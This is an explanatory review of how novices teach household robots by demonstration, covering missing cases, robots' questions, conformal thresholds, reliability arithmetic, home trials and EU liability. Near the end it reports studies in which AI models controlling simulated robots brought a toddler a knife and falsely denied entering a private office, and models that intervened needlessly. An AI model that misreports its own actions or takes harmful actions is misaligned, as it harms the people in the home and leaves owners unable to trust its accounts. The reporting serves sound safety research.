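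Their styles differed greatly, and one person needed 46 turns and another 223. One teacher built a blue wall, named it, then scattered the blocks and told the learner that this was not a blue wall. This shows that a heap is not a wall, but it gives no information about "blue", since the colour never changed. All ten knew that a researcher was playing the robot, and Ramaraj and colleagues recruited them through a research company and personal contacts, so the general public may teach real robots less patiently. Still, when prompted, people will readily give some of the information missing from a silent demonstration.

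### Cases that nobody thought to show

People who choose their own examples often stop too soon. Sena and Howard asked 30 people with no background in robotics to teach a small robot arm to get through a maze by guiding it. They were to give as many demonstrations as the robot would need to find its own way from anywhere in the starting zone. Without feedback, only seven taught the robot reasonably well, and people generally gave too few demonstrations.

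Sena and Howard then went to a plant nursery, where 36 workers taught a robot to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. Nine workers got no feedback during their lessons, and in those lessons the researchers counted 4 demonstrations with the wrong plant, 54 that taught the robot little or nothing new, and 499 positions in the tray where the robot still could not do the job. These totals are not directly comparable, since skipping one corner of the tray can add a dozen positions to the last one. If the totals cover all three lessons each worker gave, the robot failed on average at 18 or 19 of the 100 positions after a lesson. The workers knew plant sorting well, so the gaps came from not knowing what the robot needed.

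According to *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), novices who taught a robot dynamic movements without guidance began with forceful inputs aimed straight at the target. Most then varied the direction but not the force, so the robot learned little about gentler movements.

The nursery workers clearly wanted the robot to pick plants from anywhere in the tray, and it lacked only a movement that would reach some of them. A robot maker could supply that movement with a better pretrained skill. In the clean bowl example, the robot instead lacks information about what the owner wants.

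Some cases fall in between. *See and Switch* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to measure a voltage by guiding a probe to a contact. The recording is useless on a day when a small door covers the contact. A robot that understood the aim could infer that the door has to open, but it would not have seen how to open it. The researchers closed the door themselves and then had people demonstrate again, so we can't tell how many would have thought of the door on their own.

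### Clumsy demonstrations

Even when people show the right case, they may show it badly. Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, had 27 people teach a robot to press buttons on a box by moving its arm by hand, with no instructions on how to teach. Their average age was 22, and their robotics experience ranged from none to six years or more. Each person showed the robot nine buttons on a side that was easy to reach and nine on a side where the arm had to squeeze around the box. They did this three times on each of two days. The software learned from each round, then tried the same buttons and 49 new positions on the same side.

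On the first day, 12 people taught well enough for the robot to succeed in more than 80 percent of its attempts at the buttons they had shown. The other 15 averaged 60 percent that day and 86 percent on the second. Part of that rise would be expected even if their teaching had not improved, because the researchers put people in the slower group for doing badly on the first day, and some of them had probably just been unlucky. Experience with robots was a poor predictor of who taught well on the first day, since six of the 12 quicker teachers reported some, and so did four of the 15 slower ones.

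Robots that did well on the buttons people had shown also tended to do well on new positions (a correlation of 0.85). Sakr and colleagues suggest that a robot should not learn from anybody's first attempts at a task. Discarding those attempts is practical in a laboratory, where each person gave 54 demonstrations a day, but the owner of a household robot may give only one.

Here too, the meaning was clear. Each person wanted the arm to press a particular button, and a robot that inferred this could look for a better path. Vanc and colleagues' May 2026 comparison of hand-guiding, joystick and gesture supports this, since most of the failed replays came from handling faults. They also noticed that people who seemed to plan the whole job before moving the robot gave smoother demonstrations, while hesitation and repeated turning of the gripper made a replay less likely to work.

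That comparison rests on 168 demonstrations, from eight people using three methods in seven arrangements of the objects. This is a fair number to compare the methods for those eight people, but it is much weaker evidence about people in general, because each person's 21 demonstrations mostly repeat that person's habits. If a share q of the population has some habit, the chance that none of eight randomly chosen people has it is (1 − q)⁸. With q = 0.31, that chance is still 5 percent, so the experiment might not include a mistake that nearly a third of people make.

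A small sample is better at showing that something is common. If a fraction q of people share a habit, the chance that all eight participants share it is q⁸, which is below 5 percent unless q is at least 0.69. All eight found moving the arm by hand the easiest method, so most people like them probably would too. By the same calculation, at least 47 percent of similar people would skip the steps that all four Hertfordshire teachers skipped. But the eight were aged 24 to 40, had received some practical guidelines, and were not a random sample of people who might buy a robot.

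### Which flaws are more common

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites an older list by Kaiser and colleagues of what spoils demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, actions without an apparent motive, too narrow a range of situations, and a wrongly specified intention. A robot that knows the teacher's goal can often disregard unnecessary or incorrect actions, but it can't make up for too narrow a range of situations by reasoning more about the ones it saw. Uncoached teachers show much the same two kinds of problem.

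| What people do | Where researchers saw it | Can the robot recover what they mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward an object to suggest the next step | Thomaz | Yes, if its program allows for advice |
| Move clumsily or pause to check something | Sakr and colleagues, Vanc and colleagues | Yes |
| Skip a step that anyone would take for granted | Saunders and colleagues | Usually, from common knowledge |
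| Overlook something hidden from them | The lessons that Breazeal's group staged | Often, by working out what they could see |
| Leave out counterexamples | Cakmak and Thomaz | Partly, from what stays the same across the examples |
| Never show some place or obstacle | Sena and Howard | Yes, but it may not know how to do the job there |
| Never express a preference | Nobody has looked | No |

When people chose their own examples, they left something out more often than they got something wrong. In the maze, 23 of 30 teachers fell well short, and 18 of Simon's 24 teachers left more than one hypothesis open, whereas the nursery workers without feedback picked the wrong plant only four times. These counts can't be combined into an overall rate, because each experiment used its own unit and was suited to revealing one kind of flaw, and many of the gaps concerned movements rather than what people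 wanted.

There is no count of how often ordinary people show enough for their preferences to be recovered. In nearly all these experiments, as in those with coached teachers, the researchers chose the goal, and a teacher whose whole task is "pink triangle on a square" has no personal habits to leave out. People laying the table in Hertfordshire had more freedom, but no robot learned from them, and the researchers did not ask about place settings they had not laid.

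A study of unexpressed preferences would have to let owners teach their own chores, then ask what they would want done with the clean bowl and the half-finished coffee, and compare their answers with what the lesson implied. Moorman and colleagues point out that most tests with non-experts have taken place in laboratories with an experimenter present. Their planned visits, in which carers will define their own chores, come closest to these conditions. But they intend to score how much of each task the robot completes, which would reveal a missing preference only if one of the tasks depended on it.

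## Whether the robot or the teacher can tell when it has misunderstood

Owners will leave some of their preferences out, so a robot in a home will sometimes guess wrong. A wrong guess does little harm if somebody notices it in time. The robot may notice that what it has seen fits several tasks and ask which one the owner meant, or the owner may notice that the robot has the wrong idea and teach it again. Leonardo asked only when its beliefs differed from its teacher's, while other robots ask whenever their own hypotheses conflict.

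### Choosing a question

Suppose four hypotheses about clearing the table remain after the first dinner, and the robot considers them equally likely. It can ask the owner about things that were not on the table that evening, and each hypothesis predicts an answer.

| "Should I take away ..." | All tableware | Only dirty tableware | Everything except flowers | Whatever people have finished using | Value of the answer |
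|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a plate somebody has finished with | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
| a cup of coffee somebody is drinking | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.81 bits |
| a newspaper somebody is reading | no | no | yes | no | 0.81 bits |
| a clean bowl | yes | no | yes | no | 1 bit |

If the robot gives the answer "yes" a probability of p, the answer is worth, on average,

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

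bits, and one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. The question about the plate is worthless because the robot can already predict the answer. The question about the bowl is the best one, because either answer rules out two hypotheses. If the owner says no, the robot can ask about the coffee next, and if the owner says yes, it can ask about the newspaper. Two questions always settle the matter. Researchers call this active learning, because the learner chooses its own examples.

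The calculation depends on the prior. A pretrained model might start out 99 percent sure that people want clean bowls cleared away. Asking about the bowl would then yield only 0.08 bits of information on average, so a robot that asks only when it expects to learn a lot won't ask, even in the one household in a hundred that leaves its clean bowls out, where the question would be most useful.

### Simon asks questions

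*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes how researchers at Georgia Tech gave this ability to Simon, the humanoid robot that learned the word "house" from paper shapes. Simon checked every possible pair of shapes against its remaining hypotheses, then asked about a pair on which they split as evenly as possible. For example, it might ask the teacher to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle, while it looked at the circles and lit up its ears in pink.

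The 24 teachers each taught Simon four concepts. In one lesson, Simon asked nothing. In another, it asked a question after every example. In another, it asked a question only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if more than 80 percent of the possible pairs would no longer teach it anything. In the remaining lesson, it asked a question only when the teacher asked, "Do you have any questions?"

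Without questions from Simon, six people taught the concept exactly. Significantly more did so with questions, and Simon needed fewer examples. The timing of the questions made no clear difference. But the lesson without questions always came first, and each way of asking was always paired with the same concept, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier concepts.

The questions also changed how much people thought Simon had learned. After the silent lessons, they overestimated it, which is the more dangerous mistake because it leads people to stop teaching too early. After the lessons with questions, they underestimated it and kept teaching when Simon had nothing left to learn, so the questions saved no time.

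Some people felt bombarded when Simon asked a question after every example, while one found that lesson easy because it required no thought. Two-thirds of the teachers preferred a robot that waits to be invited to ask questions over one that decides when to ask. Waiting suits a teacher who already suspects that the robot is unsure. But an owner who thinks the lesson went well has no reason to ask whether the robot has questions, and some of the teachers forgot to.

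People also ignored some of Simon's questions, as the researchers had told them they could. Simon could ask to change only one piece at a time, so to reach a useful pair it sometimes had to ask about a useless one first. Some teachers suspected this, tested Simon on the pair it had asked about, and found that it already knew the answer. When Simon chose when to ask, most of the questions people declined were useless. Cakmak and colleagues warn that such questions make people less willing to answer useful ones.

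Before Simon could speak, it asked by gesture, and most people misread it. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* describes a pilot in which Simon pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked towards a group of shapes and lit its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw this did not realise that Simon was asking for a particular piece. Some thought it was pointing out a shape that mattered, or that red ears meant it was angry. These five took 32 minutes on average, compared with 25 for two people whose robot made no such gestures, and about 30 percent of their examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16 percent. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz think that people stopped keeping track of their own examples because Simon seemed to be doing it for them. With groups this small, the difference in times could easily be chance, but five misreadings out of seven are enough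 to show that the gestures were unclear.

### Questions people can answer

Simon's questions about paper shapes needed only a yes or a no, but chores raise a wider range of questions. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012), 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. Simon then asked two scripted questions about each task.

| Kind of question | Example | People who thought it the smartest | People who thought it the easiest to answer | Average time to answer |
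|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an attempt | Pours cereal and asks "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3 | 10 | 3 seconds |
| Give a demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 2 | 3 | 24 seconds |
| Say what matters | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 13 | 5 | 7 seconds |

A question about what matters can cover many cases. If the robot asks whether it matters that a bowl is clean, the answer will usually apply to plates and cups too, while a question about one particular bowl may settle only that case. People seem to prefer asking about what matters when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 people learned four small jobs from videos. They asked about 41 questions each, and 82 percent of the questions were about what mattered. They often held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked.

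However, people also had the most trouble understanding these questions. The researchers had to repeat one for several participants, none of them native speakers of English. Short answers also lost information. One person told Simon that its way of pouring cereal was fine, then wrote in the survey that it would work only with a full box. Simon would have learned to pour that way from any box. A robot that asks by performing an action may also spill the cereal before it learns that the action is wrong.

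### Setting a threshold for asking

A robot that asks about everything is no help, so it needs a rule for when to act without asking. The obvious rule is to act when it is confident enough, for example at 90 percent. This works only if the robot is well calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as its confidence suggests. If it is right only 60 percent of the time when it is 90 percent confident, it will act alone far too often.

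Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gets round this by testing the model on examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Somebody might ask the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two on the counter, one of them metal. The language model lists the possible actions and gives each a probability. The robot then decides whether to act or ask.

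1. The researchers collect N requests and note the right action for each. Each request gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model was surprised.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and put the scores in order from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one action remains, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks.

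With 19 requests and an error rate of 10 percent, the cutoff is the 18th lowest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 0.3.

| What to do with the bowl | One evening | Another evening |
|---|---|---|
| Take it to the counter | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Leave it on the table | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Put it in the cupboard | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Result | Two actions remain, so the robot asks | One action remains, so the robot acts |

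The method guarantees that the robot will keep the right action at least 90 percent of the time. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all 20 are ranked. In 18 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the robot keeps the right action. The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model lowers the bar for keeping actions, so the robot asks more questions.

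The 90 percent is an average over all requests, easy and hard, so the robot could be right about every plate, wrong about every clean bowl, and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also no longer holds if the home differs from the places where the examples were collected. Suppose the maker collected its requests in kitchens where people clear everything away. In a home that keeps clean bowls out for breakfast, the model gives "leave it on the table" a probability of 0.02, so the robot discards that action and, with only "take it to the counter" left, acts without asking. If three in ten of the family's requests depend on habits like this, and the robot handles the rest as promised, it will keep the right action only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of the time, and it cannot detect this from the calculation.

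The robot could repeat the test with the family's own requests, but the owner would have to answer at least nine questions before a robot with an error rate of 10 percent could do anything on its own. With fewer than nine examples, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every action and ask every time. The minimum rises to 19 questions for an error rate of 5 percent and 99 for 1 percent.

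### The coffee mug and the laptop

Ren and colleagues' robot finds its doubts in a language model's probabilities. A robot can also find them in the demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which MIT researchers published in May 2026, describes a robot arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it and a person nearby. Let φᵢ measure one feature of a path, such as its distance from the laptop. The researchers assume that the person gives demonstration D with probability

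P(D | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(D)).

Here θᵢ is how much the person cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is 0, the feature drops out of the sum whatever θᵢ is, so the demonstrations carry no information about whether the person cares about it.

The robot looks for such features by measuring how much each one varies. If the mug tilts by two or three degrees in every demonstration, the person was probably keeping it upright. If the mug passes the laptop at 10 centimetres, then 60, then 25, the person either didn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it. To set a standard for how much variation is a lot, the researchers simulated people who cared about each feature and people who did not. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations.

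Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried this with a real arm, which they moved by hand. Each taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed them the path it would take. In the third, it said it was unsure how to handle a particular feature, such as the laptop, and asked them to focus on that. In every condition, each participant gave three demonstrations about the laptop and three about the person, which the robot added to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

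The researchers scored the paths the robot then preferred on a scale where 1 is the full difference between the worst and best paths. The robot improved by 0.021 with the spoken explanation, but got slightly worse with no guidance (by 0.018) and after showing its path (by 0.016). The difference between the explanation and the other two conditions was statistically significant, but a gain of 0.021 is small.

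Most of the gain came from how the robot used the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it could reasonably treat them as evidence mainly about the laptop and give less weight to how the person handled everything else. Without this adjustment, the explained demonstrations also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Asking a question can therefore help because the robot knows what the answer is about, even if the person does not teach much better.

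The question was also ambiguous, although the robot was in fact uncertain about the laptop. Some people took "uncertain about the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and passed fairly close to it, while others kept the mug as far away as they could. People did not find the explained lessons less tiring. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance.

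The researchers told participants beforehand to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each condition. They also made sure the robot always named the right feature. So the experiment shows what people do with a correct hint about a goal they already have in mind. A real owner gets no such list. One who had never thought about the laptop might benefit more from the question, because it would raise the subject, or might invent a preference to answer it. An indifferent owner would have to give three more demonstrations to convey that. The researchers suggest that the robot should first ask whether the feature matters.

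### Questions that never arise

A robot that looks for variation misses whatever stays the same. For example, it would not ask how to treat clean bowls in a home where none has yet been on the table. In the simulated version of the mug task, a language model also removed features that it judged a typical person would not care about, including the distance to a bowl. This spares the owner pointless questions, but the robot would never ask a family with a fragile heirloom bowl whether to keep away from it.

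The difficulty is greater if the robot's hypotheses do not include the true task. Simon's teachers never faced this, because the researchers chose only concepts that Simon could represent. Suppose that a family leaves clean bowls out on the five evenings before a school day and puts them away on the other two. The robot considers only "all tableware" and "only dirty tableware", and starts out undecided. With the same likelihoods as before, each evening multiplies the odds by nine in favour of one rule or the other. After a week, five evenings favour "only dirty tableware" and two favour "all tableware", so the odds are 9³, or 729 to 1, for "only dirty tableware". The robot is more than 99.8 percent sure of a rule that is wrong two evenings a week, and it treats the two contrary answers as slips by the owner when they are evidence that neither rule is right.

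A robot could check for this by counting the slips. It expected a slip on one evening in ten. Two or more in a week would happen by chance 15 percent of the time, so one week isn't enough to tell. After four weeks there would be eight slips in 28 evenings, which would happen by chance about one time in 200. The robot could then conclude that something was missing from its list, though not what. This takes a month of lessons on a single habit. It is quicker to add an answer such as "none of these" to every question, as Ren and colleagues did with their robot's list of actions, and let the person explain.

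Robots have become better at noticing a different kind of error, a failed action. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a checking system to a pretrained robot model. In one example, a vegetarian says "Serve me food", and the robot looks up the person's diet in its memory and plans to put a carrot in a bowl. Another model then compares the camera images with the scene at the start of the step and classifies the step as still running, succeeded or failed. If the robot drops the carrot, it picks the carrot up again. This kind of recovery worked 80 percent of the time with the improved skills, compared with 13 percent without them.

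The checker compares the scene with the instruction that the robot wrote for itself. If the robot had misunderstood the request and planned to serve meat, the checker would report success once the meat was in the bowl. The memory helps because a correction from the person changes later plans, but the person has to notice the mistake first.

### What teachers believe the robot has learned

Teachers are poorly placed to notice when a robot has misunderstood them. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* describes today's robots as black boxes, because the person teaching cannot see what the robot has learned or where it is still unsure. People infer this from the robot's behaviour, which can mislead them.

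*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, August 2026) compares when robots learned in 20 earlier papers with when their teachers would have thought they were learning. People expect a learner to change during a lesson, as a child does. Many robots change only after the lesson, and some in these experiments never changed at all. Scripted eye movements and quick responses still convinced people that the robot was learning. These teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help the robot, although this had no effect on what it did later.

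None of the 20 papers described a robot that learned only continuously. The robot that most appeared to do so was only following people with its gaze. Dallas and colleagues also say that robots that show their learning, for example by asking the teacher to label or compare things, are easier to understand but take more work to teach. They call their work preliminary. They took the papers from a single reference list and judged for themselves what the teachers would have perceived, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

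A robot's signals can mislead its teacher. Leonardo, for example, nodded when the teacher announced the end of a task. The nod meant that the robot had registered the announcement, but a person would naturally think it had understood the task. Leonardo also glanced at the teacher when its confidence was low. The glance was less misleading because it depended on how sure the robot was, but it didn't show what the robot was unsure about.

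First impressions make false beliefs harder to correct. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, a review of 35 papers by Booth, Sharma and colleagues, cites evidence that people often anchor their view of a robot's abilities on what they see it do first. A robot that clears the table perfectly for a week will seem to understand the job, even if there was never a clean bowl on the table.

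Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues argue in *Why robots should be technical* (2020) that making robots seem human causes part of the problem. They showed 122 people online videos of a person teaching a robot the name of a cup. The robot recognised objects only by a black printed marker, accepted only exact phrases and followed a fixed order of steps. In one video the marker faced the wrong way, in another the person said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", and in another the person named the cup before showing it. Each time the robot said something had gone wrong, and the researchers asked the viewers why.

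One group first watched a short video explaining how the robot worked. A second saw a live display alongside the lesson, with the robot's camera view, the words it had recognised and the step it had reached. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. Over all three mistakes, the group that got both gave clearly more correct explanations than each of the others. The video or the display alone brought no clear overall gain, probably because people need the video to know what a red box around an object means, and need to see the box for the video to be useful. People who explained all three mistakes also thought the robot less human-like and easier to use than people who explained none. Being good with technology made no difference, which is encouraging for novices.

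Still, the robot had already alerted these people that there was a mistake to find, whereas an owner whose robot has learned the wrong rule may get no such alert. Watching the robot does not always reveal the mistake either. In the mug experiment, people who saw the robot's intended path often misjudged which feature it had misunderstood, even though they knew all four goals. Moorman and colleagues' participants predicted their robots' scores more closely when they had more feedback, but that may have been only because their robots did better.

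Booth and colleagues suggest a better way of watching, taken from research on how people learn concepts in school, in which the learner sees one thing change while everything else stays the same. For the dinner table, the robot could preview the same scene twice, with a dirty bowl and then with a clean one. If it takes both to the counter, the owner sees at once that it ignores the difference. The calculation that picks the robot's questions could pick these scenes too, since it already finds the objects on which the hypotheses disagree. It would still miss the cases that no hypothesis covers.

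Otherwise, the owner finds out from the results, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. A family that wants its clean bowls on the table will see at breakfast if the robot has put them elsewhere. But if the robot has wrongly learned that distance from the laptop doesn't matter, it may carry full cups past the keyboard for months before anyone notices.

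## How reliable a taught robot must be in a home

How reliable a taught robot has to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Coffee spilled on a laptop can ruin it, while a clean bowl in the wrong cupboard wastes a minute at breakfast, so few owners would put up with as many spills as misplaced bowls.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess about the owner's wishes is right, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly the owner's annoyance. Acting without asking costs (1 − p) × C on average. If the owner's answer settles the matter, asking costs c. So the robot should ask when

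(1 − p) × C > c,

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c/C.

If misplacing a cup is 5 times as bad as asking a question, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 80 percent sure. If giving the wrong medicine is 1,000 times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 99.9 percent sure. A robot that is 90 percent sure should therefore put the cup away without asking, but ask about the pill. A single threshold for everything, or a single error rate like the one Ren and colleagues set, will lead to too many questions about cups and too few about medicines.

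Better intent inference raises p, the chance that the robot is right, but this matters only for some jobs. In Milli and Dragan's simulation, the pedagogic robot was right 90 percent of the time with a realistic mix of teachers. At that rate, it should act alone only when a mistake is less than ten times as bad as having to ask a question. With medicines, improving from 90 to 95 percent makes no practical difference, because the robot has to ask either way.

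One of the two possible mistakes can also be worse than the other. Suppose the robot is 80 percent sure that somebody has finished with a cup of coffee, and that taking away a cup someone still wants is five times as bad as leaving a finished one on the table. If leaving a finished cup counts as a harm of 1, the average harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for taking the cup and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it. The robot should leave the cup without asking, although the cup is probably finished.

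A wrongly learned rule causes a loss every time the robot applies it. Suppose a pretrained model is 99 percent sure that people want clean bowls cleared away, and clearing them wrongly is a loss of 5. The expected loss on one evening is only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, far less than the loss from asking a question. But if a mistake would go uncorrected for 100 evenings, the expected loss is 5, so a question on the first evening is worth asking. However, a household may have a hundred such customs, and the loss from each question grows as people tire of answering.

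AI models do not yet weigh these consequences well. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests them in a simulated house, where they control a robot and connected devices and must decide whether to step in. They generally stepped in wrongly more often than they failed to step in when needed, although Google's Gemma often did nothing when it should have acted. OpenAI's Astra, the highest scorer, shut off the water even though it had already captured a tipped-over can. The benchmark counts a needless intervention and a missed emergency as equal failures, so its scores cannot show which model would be safer to live with.

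A robot can also get a high success rate by constantly asking for help. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore considers success rate together with the share of time a robot spends stopped or asking for help. Both measures depend heavily on the threshold designers choose for when the robot should stop or ask.

### How small errors add up

Clearing one plate means finding it, reaching for it, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it and putting it down, and a full table takes many more steps. If a chore has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all ten right about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

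| Success at each step | Ten-step chore | Thirty evenings without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 74% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that one failed step spoils the chore. A robot that notices a failure and tries again does better. If it recovers from 80 percent of its failures, as Wang and colleagues' system did with dropped objects, a step that works 95 percent of the time on the first try succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99 percent of the time, and the success rate for the ten-step chore rises from about 60 percent to about 90 percent.

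Retrying does not help if the robot has learned the wrong rule. If a robot has an 80 percent chance of having learned the right rule and completes the chore 90 percent of the time, the owner has a 72 percent chance of getting what they wanted.

### How many clean runs prove a skill

Suppose a robot fails at a chore with probability f. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

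(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. Three hundred runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot fails less than 1 percent of the time. If it fails once, reaching the same conclusion takes about 470 runs in total.

The approximation is inaccurate for very small n, but the exact equation still works. With n = 1 it gives f = 0.95, so an owner who gives one demonstration and watches the robot repeat it once has shown only that it succeeds at least 5 percent of the time.

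Combining this with the asking threshold shows how long an owner would have to watch the robot before it could reasonably act alone. The costs are illustrative, and a question again has a cost of 1.

| Mistake | Cost | Reliability needed to act alone | Clean runs to prove it | At one run a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the wrong place | 5 | 80% | 14 | two weeks |
| Broken glass | 50 | 98% | 149 | five months |
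| Wrong medicine | 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 | eight years |

The runs also have to include the difficult cases. If a clean bowl turns up on one evening in 100, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 300 evenings, and a typical household will see only two or three. If the owner corrects the robot, its behaviour may change in other ways too, so strictly speaking, the count starts again.

Makers can test a skill faster than owners can, because a thousand robots with the same skill can complete 300 runs in an evening, while a skill taught by an owner exists in only one home. A maker could, however, test the teaching method instead of each skill. If 300 naive users each taught a robot a chore of their own and every robot then did it properly, the maker would know that fewer than 1 percent of such lessons go wrong. Research is a long way from that result. In the study by Moorman and colleagues,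 robots taught by the best-supported participants passed only 56 percent of their checkpoints.

Another way to measure reliability is to count how often somebody has to help the robot as it runs. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes tests in which a robot repeats a task, typically for an hour, and an intervention is recorded whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. These longer runs expose problems that single trials hide, such as small errors that build up until the robot gets stuck. But by the same reasoning as before, an hour without help shows only that the robot needs help less than three times an hour. It would have to run for three days without help to show that it needs help less than once a day.

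### What happens in real homes

The best recent evidence from private homes comes from Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes how the company tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco where it had never collected data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed, using objects that had not appeared in its training for those tasks. Figure set the scoring rules beforehand. For the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. A partly finished job earned no credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person stepped in for safety reasons.

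The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. An identical model without the pretraining on human behaviour managed 8 or 9 percent. This large improvement is good evidence for the makers' view, since no owner taught the robot anything. If the living room went about as well as the average, and each of its 14 toys was equally hard, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time but still failed about 44 percent of its attempts at the whole room. Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

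These were test visits, with goals that Figure had defined. No company or laboratory seems to have published a success rate for a household robot over months in private homes. The closest figures come from a wheeled robot with one arm that carried things and delivered messages in an elderly-care facility and a university office building, where it had to open closed doors and ride in lifts among people. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarises Schulze and colleagues' 2025 field tests, in which the robot succeeded in 88.6 percent of 79 runs at one site and 80 percent of 40 runs at the other. At those rates, staff who sent it on ten errands a day would have had to deal with one or two failures, even though engineers had built its skills for this work.

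Long use also reveals failures unrelated to the task. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to log missed dockings, lost network connections and drifting clocks, and how long the robot takes to recover from each. Short trials rarely reveal these problems or the work they create for carers. A robot that has been taught to clear the table can't do so if it failed to dock and its battery is flat.

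Results in simulation are similar. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that the best score in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index was almost 90 percent on one laboratory-style benchmark but 12.4 percent on BEHAVIOR-1K, a more realistic set of 1,000 household activities. Figure's later score of 56 percent is not directly comparable, because it covers three chores the robot was specifically trained to do. A change of house alone can lower a score. In *HomeLoop*, Gemma succeeded in 60 percent of its tasks in the main house and 42 percent of the same mix of tasks in ten others.

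A success rate also counts a towel on the floor and an injured child as the same failure. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in writing, but often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so robots in homes should not be expected to fail at these rates. The results still suggest that an owner should not rely on a robot's own account of what it did while the owner was out.

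### Who answers for what the owner taught

Suppose an owner teaches a robot to carry hot soup to the table, and some weeks later the robot spills it on a guest. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the maker often won't be able to avoid liability by arguing that the robot was safe until the owner taught it.

The directive makes manufacturers compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost private data caused by a defective product, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It covers software as well as machines. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A robot that is merely bad at clearing tables is not defective in this sense, so its owner would have to rely on the contract of sale.

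When judging the robot's safety, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software within their control. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates, so this exception covers software defects in a home robot that improves through updates from its maker.

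The directive does not mention lessons given by owners, so the maker could still blame the lesson rather than the software. But under the directive, courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe. Researchers have published evidence for 20 years that inexperienced users give flawed demonstrations, so a maker could hardly call them unforeseeable. The maker would have a better case if the robot had done exactly what the owner plainly wanted and no sensible safeguard would have prevented the accident.

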